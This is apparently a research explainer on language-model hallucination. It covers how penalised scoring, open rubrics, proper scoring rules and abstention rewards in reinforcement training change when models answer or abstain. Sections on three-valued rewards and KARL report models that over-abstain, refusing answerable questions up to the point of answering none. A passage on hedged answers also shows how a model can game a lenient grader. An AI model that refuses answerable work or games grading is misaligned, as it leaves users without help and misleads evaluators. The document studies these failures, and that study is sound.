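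Other critics doubt that changing the incentives could help much. In the blog post *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*, Abbott argues that developers train language models to produce fluent text, so there is no reason to expect the models to tell true statements from false ones. He compares them to a 3D printer, which can make an intricate object but can't judge whether it will do its job. This fits the first half of Kalai's argument. But the proposed remedy concerns the tests that guide later training, and Vempala himself told IBM that softening the penalty for "I don't know" during pretraining might have undesirable consequences.

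Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, make the strongest version of the objection. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current chatbots, must always produce a next word, so in their view it never chooses between answering and abstaining. They add that its internal probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text, and that it has no real representation of its own knowledge. Their evidence comes from an external checker that compares each claim with a structured database and blocks any that fail. It prevented all false answers in their tests.

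The checker's success shows that a good database catches errors. Supporters of better scoring can accept that, since it doesn't show that incentives fail. A model that has to write a next word can still abstain, because "I don't know" is itself a sequence of words. Experiments can test whether a model is able to abstain at the right times, and GPT-5-mini abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' internal probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones much better than chance. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that teaching a model to refuse unanswerable questions was straightforward and didn't harm its other work.

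The critics are right that models have only a patchy sense of what they don't know. According to Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?* (2026), Anthropic found a circuit in one of its models that produces "I don't know" by default and switches off when a name seems familiar. When the name is familiar but the model has no useful information about the person, it makes up an answer. Better grading encourages a model to act on whatever sense it has of its own ignorance, but can't create that sense. When Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 that mistakes would count heavily against them, all four still got so many answers wrong that they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

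## Scoring that makes "I don't know" worth saying

A test can make blind guessing unprofitable by taking points off for wrong answers. Schools tried this long before chatbots existed.

### Penalties in school exams

Formula scoring, the traditional method, deducts a fraction of a point for each wrong answer to a multiple-choice question:

score = right − wrong / (k − 1)

Here k is the number of options. With five options, a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, which was the rule on the American SAT until 2016. A random guess is right one time in five, so it scores 1/5 − (4/5 × 1/4) = 0 on average, the same as a blank.

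Budescu and Bar-Hillel criticised formula scoring in *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993). Exams that used it usually told students not to guess. But a random guess neither gains nor loses points on average, and a student who can rule out even one option gains on average by guessing, so students who obey the instruction tend to lose points to students who ignore it. Students also differ in how much risk they will take and how well they judge their own knowledge, and under formula scoring these traits affect a mark that should measure what they know. Budescu and Bar-Hillel recommended counting only right answers.

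This objection is weaker for chatbots. An examiner wants to find out what a student has learned, and the student's willingness to guess gets in the way of that. But someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose cares a great deal whether it guesses.

Engineers arrived at similar arithmetic while building machines that read printed characters. Such a machine can reject an unclear character and leave it to a person. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a misreading and r for a rejection. Under a rule C. K. Chow published in 1970, the machine should reject a character whenever its best reading has less than a 1 − r chance of being right. If the penalty for a rejection is a quarter of the penalty for an error, the machine should reject any character whose best reading is less than 75% likely to be right. Chow proved that no other rule makes fewer errors for the same number of rejections, if the machine's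 probabilities are accurate.

### The confidence threshold

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer, where L is the error penalty. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, the guess earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

This is more than 0 when p × (1 + L) > L. The model should therefore answer only if

p > t, where t = L / (1 + L)

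The confidence threshold, t, is the probability of being right above which answering scores better than abstaining.

| Error penalty (L) | Confidence threshold (t) | Average score of a guess that is 60% likely to be right | 80% likely | 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

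The row for L = 0 is ordinary binary grading. The old SAT penalty of a quarter of a point gives a threshold of 20%, the same as the chance of randomly guessing the right answer from five options. That explains why the penalty did so little to discourage students with a vague idea of the answer from guessing.

An examiner can avoid negative marks and get the same result by giving credit t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. A guess then earns p on average and an abstention earns t, so the model should again answer only when p > t. Subtracting t and dividing by 1 − t converts these marks to the earlier ones. A right answer stays at 1, an abstention becomes 0, and a wrong answer becomes −t/(1 − t), which equals −L. Average scores convert in the same way, so both schemes rank models identically. But at L = 3, a model that abstains on every question scores 0 with penalties and 75% with credit.

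This arithmetic assumes that the grader notices every error. That is reasonable with an answer key but not with the raters described earlier.

### Two OpenAI models under a penalty

In the earlier SimpleQA comparison, o4-mini gave 20.6% right answers and 76.8% wrong ones, against 16.0% and 20.8% for GPT-5-mini. The average score with a penalty is the share of right answers minus L times the share of wrong ones:

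| Error penalty (L) | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | Abstaining on every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 | 20.6 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 0 |
| 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 | 0 |
| 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 | 0 |

The ranking reverses when L exceeds 4.6/56.0, or about 0.08. GPT-5-mini is therefore the better choice on these questions for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good.

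At L = 1, both models score below a model that abstains every time. A model's average score is positive only if the share of attempted questions it gets right exceeds t, which is 50% at L = 1. GPT-5-mini was right on 43% of the questions it attempted and o4-mini on 21%. Both could have scored higher, without knowing more, by withholding more of their doubtful answers.

However, nobody had told the models that wrong answers would lose points. Students could fairly complain if they learned of such a rule only after an exam. A model that judges its own knowledge well could get the same scores if it assumed that wrong guesses carried no penalty.

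### Stating the rules in the question

Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which put the scoring rule for errors and abstentions in the prompt beside the question, for example with a note that an abstention earns 75% credit. The model can then guess freely when errors carry no penalty and abstain more when the penalty is high. A model that does well at several penalty levels has shown that it can adjust its abstentions to the scoring.

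Their experiment tested whether open rubrics would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. It used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The method was a simple consistency check in which the model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

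Without a stated rubric, the check sharply reduced wrong answers but also reduced right ones. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores at L = 0 and L = 1.

| Model, no rubric stated | Right, unaided | Right, with check | Wrong, unaided | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
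| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

GPT-5's error rate was 30 points lower, while its accuracy was 7 points lower. Most users would probably accept that trade, but GPT-5 would score worse on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

The team then stated the rubric and repeated the test at L = 0, 1, 3 and 9. The table gives average scores (1 is perfect) for the two lowest penalties.

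| Model, rubric stated | L = 0, unaided | L = 0, with check | L = 1, unaided | L = 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check now improved the score of every model at every penalty, including 3 and 9, so a developer would have no reason to reject it. The gains at L = 0 are only a point or two and come from a different procedure. Under the rubric, a model should never abstain when errors carry no penalty, so the team had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of withholding both.

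Most of the incentive to adopt the check comes from the penalty itself, not from stating it. Even with no rubric in the prompt, a penalty of about half a point would have made the check worthwhile for all four models. Stating the rubric helped separately by changing the models' behaviour. Grok 4's unaided score at L = 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 once the prompt mentioned the penalty. Claude Opus 4.5, which abstained on about a third of the questions by default, gained 9 points of plain accuracy when the prompt told it to guess.

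The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four unaided models scored below zero. At L = 3, their answers were right less than 75% of the time, even though the prompt instructed them to answer only if they were more than 75% sure.

The experiment used one set of short factual questions and each model's default settings, so it isn't a fair comparison of the four companies' models. The check also takes three calls to the model instead of one, and it can't catch an error that the model makes consistently, such as naming Almaty both times.

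### Announcing payoffs in a prompt

Users and companies can also say in their own prompts how answers will be scored, without waiting for benchmarks to change. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt that asks the model for a numerical confidence in its answer, states the scores for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

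In the main test, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 and an abstention earned 0.4. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so answering scores better than abstaining only when p is above 70%.

The team also had to tell well-aimed abstentions from indiscriminate ones, because a model can lower its error rate just by refusing more questions. Whenever a model abstained, they asked it for its best guess anyway. They then calculated

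J = share of would-be errors withheld + share of would-be right answers given − 1

A model scores 1 if it answers every question it would get right and abstains on the rest, and 0 if it refuses every question or abstains at random.

The questions came from PopQA, which emphasises obscure facts. The last column was added for this report and applies the payoffs 1, −1 and 0.4 to the reported results, including those from prompts that didn't mention the payoffs.

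| Model and prompt | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | J | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, question only | 97% | 53% | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5 mini, told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, question only | 100% | 44% | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 70% | 33% | 0.31 | 0.36 |
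| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 71% | 32% | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B, question only | 96% | 68% | 0.05 | −0.34 |
| Llama 3 8B, told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 0.2% | 12% | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3 8B, I-CALM | 45% | 52% | 0.49 | 0.21 |

Measured by J, the full prompt was best at choosing which answers to withhold. It also kept Llama 3 from refusing nearly everything, as that model did when told to admit uncertainty. But under the payoffs the prompt announced, all three models still answered too often. Abstaining on every question would have earned 0.40, more than any of them earned with I-CALM. Only GPT-5 mini with the plain instruction earned more than 0.40.

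Models also respond to payoffs in ways that the arithmetic doesn't predict. In a test on GPT-5 mini, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 should have raised the confidence threshold for answering from 70% to more than 99%, but the share of its answers that were wrong barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 cut that share to 28.5%. Abstaining then always scored higher than answering, yet the model still answered about two-thirds of the questions it was able to get right.

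Penalties for wrong answers and credit for abstaining are equivalent for a model that maximises its expected score, but Zong and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini treated them very differently. Kalai and colleagues chose to state credit for abstaining because it was simpler, and a small test suggested that penalties worked about as well. Their prompts stated the threshold, so the models may not have had to calculate it.

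### Net scores and AA-Omniscience

Some published evaluations subtract points for errors. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues consider this threshold arguably better than the usual 0%, but not suitable for every use.

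*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, applies the same rule to questions about business, law, health, software and other fields. It launched with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The score is the average multiplied by 100, so it ranges from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. The paper reported that only three models scored above 0. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, both with 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score because it guessed less.

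Scores have risen a lot since then. On the current version, launched in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the improvement since 2025 is probably larger than the difference in scores.

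Claude Fable 5.1 also has the highest accuracy, 68%. With a net score of 46, it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. The published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong and left the rest unanswered or only partly answered. Which model is better depends on L:

| Error penalty (L) | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
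| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 |

Fable leads until L reaches about 0.5, a threshold of 35%, and Carbon leads beyond that. The crossing point is approximate because the figures are rounded.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and abstentions. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. It was therefore wrong on 86% of the remaining 43% of questions, which is about 37% of all questions, or 0.65 wrong answers for every right one. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* mistakenly divided 86 by 57 and concluded that the model gave 1.51 wrong answers for every right one.

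The hallucination rate can also get worse when a model learns more. A model with 60 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 30 abstentions has a rate of 10/40, or 25%. If it learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined, the rate doubles to 10/20, or 50%, though it makes no more errors than before. A model that refused every question would have a rate of 0%. On an earlier version of the page, Artificial Analysis listed a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest rate, 1%. It is harder to top the net score by refusing, because refusing every question scores only 0.

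Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models counts accuracy and hallucination separately instead of using the net score. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* assigns 10% of the total to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination.

### Products that search documents

Many companies connect a language model to their own documents through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The product searches the documents for relevant passages and passes them to the model. Customers usually want the product to answer from the documents or reply that they don't contain the answer.

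Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, tested three of these products in August 2026 with L = 4, which sets the threshold at 80%. They loaded each product with one document per question, then asked it 1,000 short factual questions three times each. For 18 questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer. They kept these as traps and counted any answer as wrong, even a true one, because the product could only have got it from the model's memory. They didn't tell the products about the scoring.

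| System | Right | Abstained | Right when it answered | Trap questions answered | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 4 | Score at L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% | 0.925 | 0.862 | 0.757 |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% | 0.916 | 0.793 | 0.588 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% | 0.840 | 0.767 | 0.645 |

The products were almost equally accurate when they answered, and differed mainly in how often they answered. Gemini had the most right answers but also answered 53 of 54 trap questions, and its score fell fastest as L rose. An OpenAI model working without documents scored −1.933 at L = 4, so adding documents made far more difference than the choice of product.

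Gemini's score is low partly because it answered 33 trap questions correctly and the team counted those answers as errors. If they had counted as right, Gemini would have scored about 0.85 at L = 4, still behind OpenAI, but it would have led at L = 1 and stayed ahead of CustomGPT.ai at L = 9. The rule makes sense for a product that has promised to use only the customer's documents, but it doesn't measure whether the answers were true.

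All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, but their product didn't win. They disclosed their affiliation, released their logs and had a panel of three language models from different companies grade the answers blind. They instructed the OpenAI and Gemini products to decline when the documents lacked the answer, but mistakenly left this instruction out for CustomGPT.ai, which still declined most often.

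Outside the trap questions, nearly all the wrong answers from Gemini and CustomGPT.ai came with retrieved passages. This suggests a different failure, in which the model finds a passage that seems to answer the question but doesn't.

In the same month, Setiawan's *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) studied this failure under controlled conditions. Setiawan gave three small open models the same questions with different sets of passages. One set didn't contain the answer. In another, Setiawan had edited a passage to support a wrong answer, for instance by replacing the singer Tami Lynn with Anne Archer in a passage about who recorded a song. The prompt told the models to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information.

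When the answer was missing, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. When one passage was misleading, they answered 41.6% on average, ranging from 13.6% to 74.3% across models and question sets. In 63% of those answers, they repeated the planted name. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering lowered the average only to 37.8%.

Setiawan also tried abstaining whenever an answer conflicted with what the model would say from memory. This cut the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3%, but the models then answered only 33.4% of the questions with good passages, down from 79.3%.

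The models he tested have between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may be harder to mislead. Still, the result shows a limit of any scoring rule based on a threshold. The rule sets when a model should answer, given its estimate of p, but a convincing false passage raises the estimate itself. A model that is wrongly 95% sure will answer even at L = 9.

### Choosing a penalty, or scoring the probability

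The comparison of Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 shows how much depends on who sets L. The right value of L varies with the question. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the weight limit of a lift does more harm than inventing the meaning of an acronym, and that overstating the limit on the lift's sign is worse than a small mistake in helping a student study. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which is consistent with any positive L.

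A benchmark designer can avoid choosing L by reporting the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Readers can then calculate the score for any L. Testing the model at several stated penalties, as in the open-rubric experiment, also shows whether it adapts to them.

Another solution is to ask for a probability and score that. If a model states confidence c in its answer, the Brier score is

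(c − o)²

where o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. If the true chance of being right is p, the average score is

p × (1 − c)² + (1 − p) × c²

which is smallest when c = p. Suppose a model's guess that Almaty is the capital has, as far as the model can tell, a 30% chance of being right. Stating 30% gives an average Brier score of 0.21 and stating 90% gives 0.57. A rule under which honest reporting gives the best average result is called a proper scoring rule. The logarithmic penalty used in pretraining is another.

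Penalised scoring only tests whether a model's confidence falls on the correct side of one threshold, while the Brier score takes in every threshold at once. Suppose a model answers whenever c exceeds t and takes credit t otherwise. Averaging its score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

(1 + o)/2 − (c − o)²/2

The first term rewards correct answers, and the second is half the Brier score. Both are needed because a model that gets every answer wrong and states 0% confidence each time has a perfect Brier score of 0. The full formula gives that model only 0.5, the same as it would get for abstaining every time.

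Calibration error has the same flaw and a second one. To calculate it, researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the difference between the average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average these differences. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that is always wrong at 0% confidence, which gets a perfect result. They also describe a model that is always right but states 0% confidence, which never hallucinates but has the worst possible calibration error.

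Calibration error also doesn't measure whether stated confidence helps the reader tell right answers from wrong ones. The writer in the earlier example was right on 80% of his 60 confident answers and 30% of his 40 hedged ones. His calibration error is 0 if he states 80% and 30%, but it is also 0 if he states 60% on every answer, because 60% of his answers are right overall. The Brier score does get worse, rising from 0.18 to 0.24.

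The measures also ranked methods differently in practice. Zong and colleagues compared I-CALM on GPT-5 mini with a simpler method that ranks answers by stated confidence and withholds the lowest. When both methods gave the same number of answers, I-CALM scored better on calibration error (0.104 against 0.172) and Brier score (0.186 against 0.218), but 35.5% of its answers were wrong, compared with 32.3% for the simpler method.

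### Unstated thresholds, hedged guesses and long answers

People who use chatbots rarely state how sure they want an answer to be. Kalai and colleagues concede that this makes tests without a stated rubric closer to ordinary use. A model could learn to say "I don't know" when it sees a scoring rule and guess the rest of the time, so good results with stated rubrics don't guarantee caution in conversation. The retrieval study avoids this problem by scoring the products' default behaviour, but its results depend on the researchers' choice of L. A company that runs a chatbot for a particular purpose is better placed than its users to choose a threshold, and could write it into the model's standing instructions.

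Hedged answers are also hard to sort into right, wrong and abstained. "I don't know for certain, but it may be Almaty" could count as a guess or an abstention, and if the grader decides after seeing whether the answer is right, a model can gain points by hedging. Suppose a guess has a 30% chance of being right and L is 3. Stated plainly, the guess scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average, so the model should abstain. But if the grader counts the hedged version as correct when it is right and as an abstention when it is wrong, it scores 0.3 on average. That is more than the 0 for abstaining, so the model should always guess, just as under binary grading.

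Do Rosario and colleagues reduced this risk by having a separate model classify each reply as an attempt or an abstention before the judges compared it with the answer key. The score then depends on the classifier, which failed without warning during trial runs. If they hadn't caught the failure, the backup procedure would have counted every abstention as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues call their three categories deliberately simple and would like tests that give suitable credit to replies such as "I would guess".

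Long answers are even harder to score, because one reply can contain many claims. In the earlier example, an answer has 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true. Let L be 3. If each claim is scored separately, it scores 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8 on average, and the answer scores 16. A model would then gain by adding any claim that is more than 75% likely to be true, useful or not, so this method again rewards length. If one false claim makes the whole answer wrong, the answer has a 36% chance of being right and scores about −1.6 on average. A model would do better to decline, even though 19 of its 20 claims would typically be true. Zong and colleagues leave answers with several claims to future work, and the other penalised tests described here also use short questions with a single answer.

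## Training models with rewards for abstaining

Penalizing wrong answers on a test affects a model only if its developers care about that test, and they may not. Developers can also penalize wrong answers during training. When they train a model on whether its answers pass a check, they usually give an abstention the same reward as a wrong answer. The simplest change is to give abstentions a separate reward.

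### A reward with three values

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and an abstention earns r. A guess with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, as under the I-CALM payoffs, so answering earns more than abstaining when

p > (1 + r) / 2

This is the same confidence threshold as in the penalized tests, on a different scale. For example, r = 0.5 has the same effect as an error penalty of L = 3.

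| Reward for abstaining (r) | Confidence threshold | Guess 30% likely to be right (earns −0.4 on average) | Guess 60% likely (earns 0.2) | Guess 80% likely (earns 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| 0 | 50% | Abstain | Answer | Answer |
| 0.5 | 75% | Abstain | Abstain | Answer |

Setting r to −1 gives the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, under which any guess is worth making. Setting it to 1 means no answer can earn more than "I don't know".

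The rule depends on p, which the model isn't given. The reward arrives only after the reply, so the model has to learn which questions it is likely to get wrong. If it can answer 40 of 100 questions but can't tell which, every guess is 40% likely to be right. With r = 0, its best policy is then to abstain on all 100, which earns 0, because answering them all earns 40 − 60 = −20. If the same model can sort the questions into 50 that it gets right 70% of the time and 50 that it gets right 10% of the time, it can answer only the first group and earn 35 − 15 = 20. If r rose to 0.5, even this model would do best to abstain on every question, because 70% is below the 75% threshold.

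### What a right-or-wrong reward does to abstention

Most studies of such rewards use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several replies to the same question, often eight, and the algorithm computes for each one

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely.

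If six of the eight replies are wrong and two are "I don't know", a right-or-wrong reward gives all eight the same score, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. This reward never makes an abstention more likely, and if one of the six guesses is right, it makes both abstentions less likely, because the group average rises above the reward for abstaining.

This would explain why the models in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* stopped declining unanswerable questions after training on mathematics. The same thing happens with factual questions. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, with a right-or-wrong reward on CRAG, a set of factual questions. Without documents to consult, the model abstained on 21% of the test questions before training and 0.2% afterwards. Its share of right answers rose by 5 percentage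 points and its share of wrong answers by 16.

With r = 0, the average reward in the group of six wrong answers and two abstentions is −0.75, so each abstention has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6. If one of the six guesses is right, the average is −0.5 and the abstentions still have a positive advantage. This holds whenever the wrong answers in the group outnumber the right ones, which is the 50% threshold applied to a small sample. The samples give a rough estimate of p for each training question, and the model has to generalize from these estimates to questions it hasn't seen.

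### TruthRL

Wei and colleagues tested this reward by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, with another language model judging whether each answer was right. The table gives the Llama model's results on CRAG when it could consult retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Imitating correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
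| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-valued reward, r = 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the three-valued reward lowered accuracy by less than 4 percentage points and halved the errors. The model trained with it also abstained mostly when it should. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time and got the rest wrong, while the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward was wrong nearly every time. The behaviour carried over to three other sets of factual questions, and accuracy on school mathematics was 84.6%, up from 83.0%.

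The team also varied r and concluded that 0 gave the best balance. That conclusion depends on their "truthfulness" score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is exactly what a model with r = 0 is trained to maximize. The last three columns below give the same three models' scores with other values for an abstention.

| r during training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if an abstention is worth −0.5 | Worth 0 | Worth 0.5 |
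|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 23.1 | 30.8 | 38.5 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 25.2 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 17.9 | 34.7 | 51.6 |

The model with r = 0.5 is the best of the three for a user who would rather see an abstention than an answer that is 70% likely to be right. The model with r = −0.5 doesn't come first under any of these scores, though it trails by only about 2 points under its own.

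### Models that stop answering

Other models have reacted much more strongly to the same adjustment. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I Don't Know" added as a fifth option.

| r | Granite-3.3-2B: right | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen-3-4B: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
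| −0.5 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

The paper's abstract reports that rewards from about −0.25 to 0.3 cut errors "without severe accuracy degradation". That is a fair description of Qwen but not of Granite, which lost two-thirds of its right answers at r = 0 and all of them at 0.3. Granite may have behaved like the invented model that couldn't sort its questions. It had been right on 47% of the questions before training, just under the 50% threshold for r = 0, so abstaining on everything was already a decent policy. Qwen had been right on 67.5%, slightly above the 65% threshold for r = 0.3. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Granite's drop is far too large to be noise.

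Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found a second reason for this kind of collapse, in the algorithm itself. Early in training, most of the groups that affect abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the advantage of an abstention in such a group doesn't depend on r. In the example above, it is about 1.7 whether r is 0 or −0.9. Lowering r to keep the model answering therefore doesn't help in these groups. In their runs with r = 0, accuracy dropped early at every batch size, and with the smallest batches the model soon abstained on every question. Every reply in every group then earned the same reward, so all advantages were 0 and learning stopped. The team calls this the "abstention trap".

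Their remedy, KARL, makes the reward depend on whether the model appears able to answer the question. The model writes eight replies to each question. If at least one is right, right answers earn 1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. A model that names Astana once and Almaty seven times therefore learns to say Astana more often, and abstaining on that question would earn the same −1 as naming Almaty.

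Sampling eight replies also sets a threshold for answering, though the paper doesn't put it this way. If the other seven replies are all attempts, an abstention earns 1 with probability (1 − p)⁷ and −1 otherwise, so answering earns more on average when p > (1 − p)⁷, or above roughly 20%. KARL therefore initially encourages guessing far more than a three-valued reward with r = 0 does. The threshold rises towards 50% as more of the replies become abstentions.

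The new reward alone did not prevent excessive abstention. On Natural Questions, a set of questions typed into Google, Llama-3.1-8B trained with it answered 36.0% correctly and abstained on 50.0%. The plain three-valued reward gave much the same result. The team therefore split training into two stages. In the first, half the questions use an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, which favours answering, and the other half use the KARL reward, which preserves abstention. The second stage uses only the KARL reward and turns persistent errors into abstentions.

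| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three-valued, r = 0 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | −21.5 |
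| Qwen2.5-7B, right-or-wrong reward | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% | −26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, three-valued, r = 0 | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 |

KARL preserves more right answers, but whether it is better overall depends on how harmful errors are. Compared with the three-valued reward, KARL gave the Qwen model 14.4 points more right answers and 19.1 points more wrong ones, so the extra answers were right about 43% of the time. Someone who wants an answer only when it is more likely right than wrong would be better off without them.

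The paper instead ranks the methods by a "reliability" score, with the shares written as fractions:

(1 − abstained) × (1 − wrong) + abstained × right

By this measure KARL leads in seven of the eight comparisons (two models on four sets of questions). The exception is Qwen2.5-7B on a multiple-choice science test, where the three-valued reward scored 91.1 and KARL 89.4. But the formula can give a model a higher score for answering wrongly than for abstaining. A model that knows nothing scores 0 if it abstains on every question, but 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if it abstains on half and answers the other half wrongly. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, also argue that the measure encourages hallucination.

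Over-abstention can also spread to subjects outside the training. After the three-valued training on Google questions, the Llama model's accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 64.3% to 53.4%, and it abstained on 28% of them. With KARL it scored 62.5%. Training by imitation does worse still. An older method, R-Tuning, finds the questions that a model never answers correctly and trains it to copy "I don't know" as the answer. After Wei and colleagues did this with factual questions, the model declined 91% of school mathematics problems, although it had solved 83% of them before.

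### Rewarding honest confidence

Choosing r during training fixes one threshold for everybody. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted a single model that could serve any threshold. They first tried Kalai and colleagues' open rubrics. Each training problem came with a randomly chosen threshold t and a sentence stating the penalty, and the reward followed the stated rule. The model, Qwen3-4B, learned to refuse more often, but its refusals hardly depended on t, and it refused problems even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty.

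They then asked the model to state its confidence as a number and rewarded the number. If c is the stated confidence, and o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

o − (c − o)²

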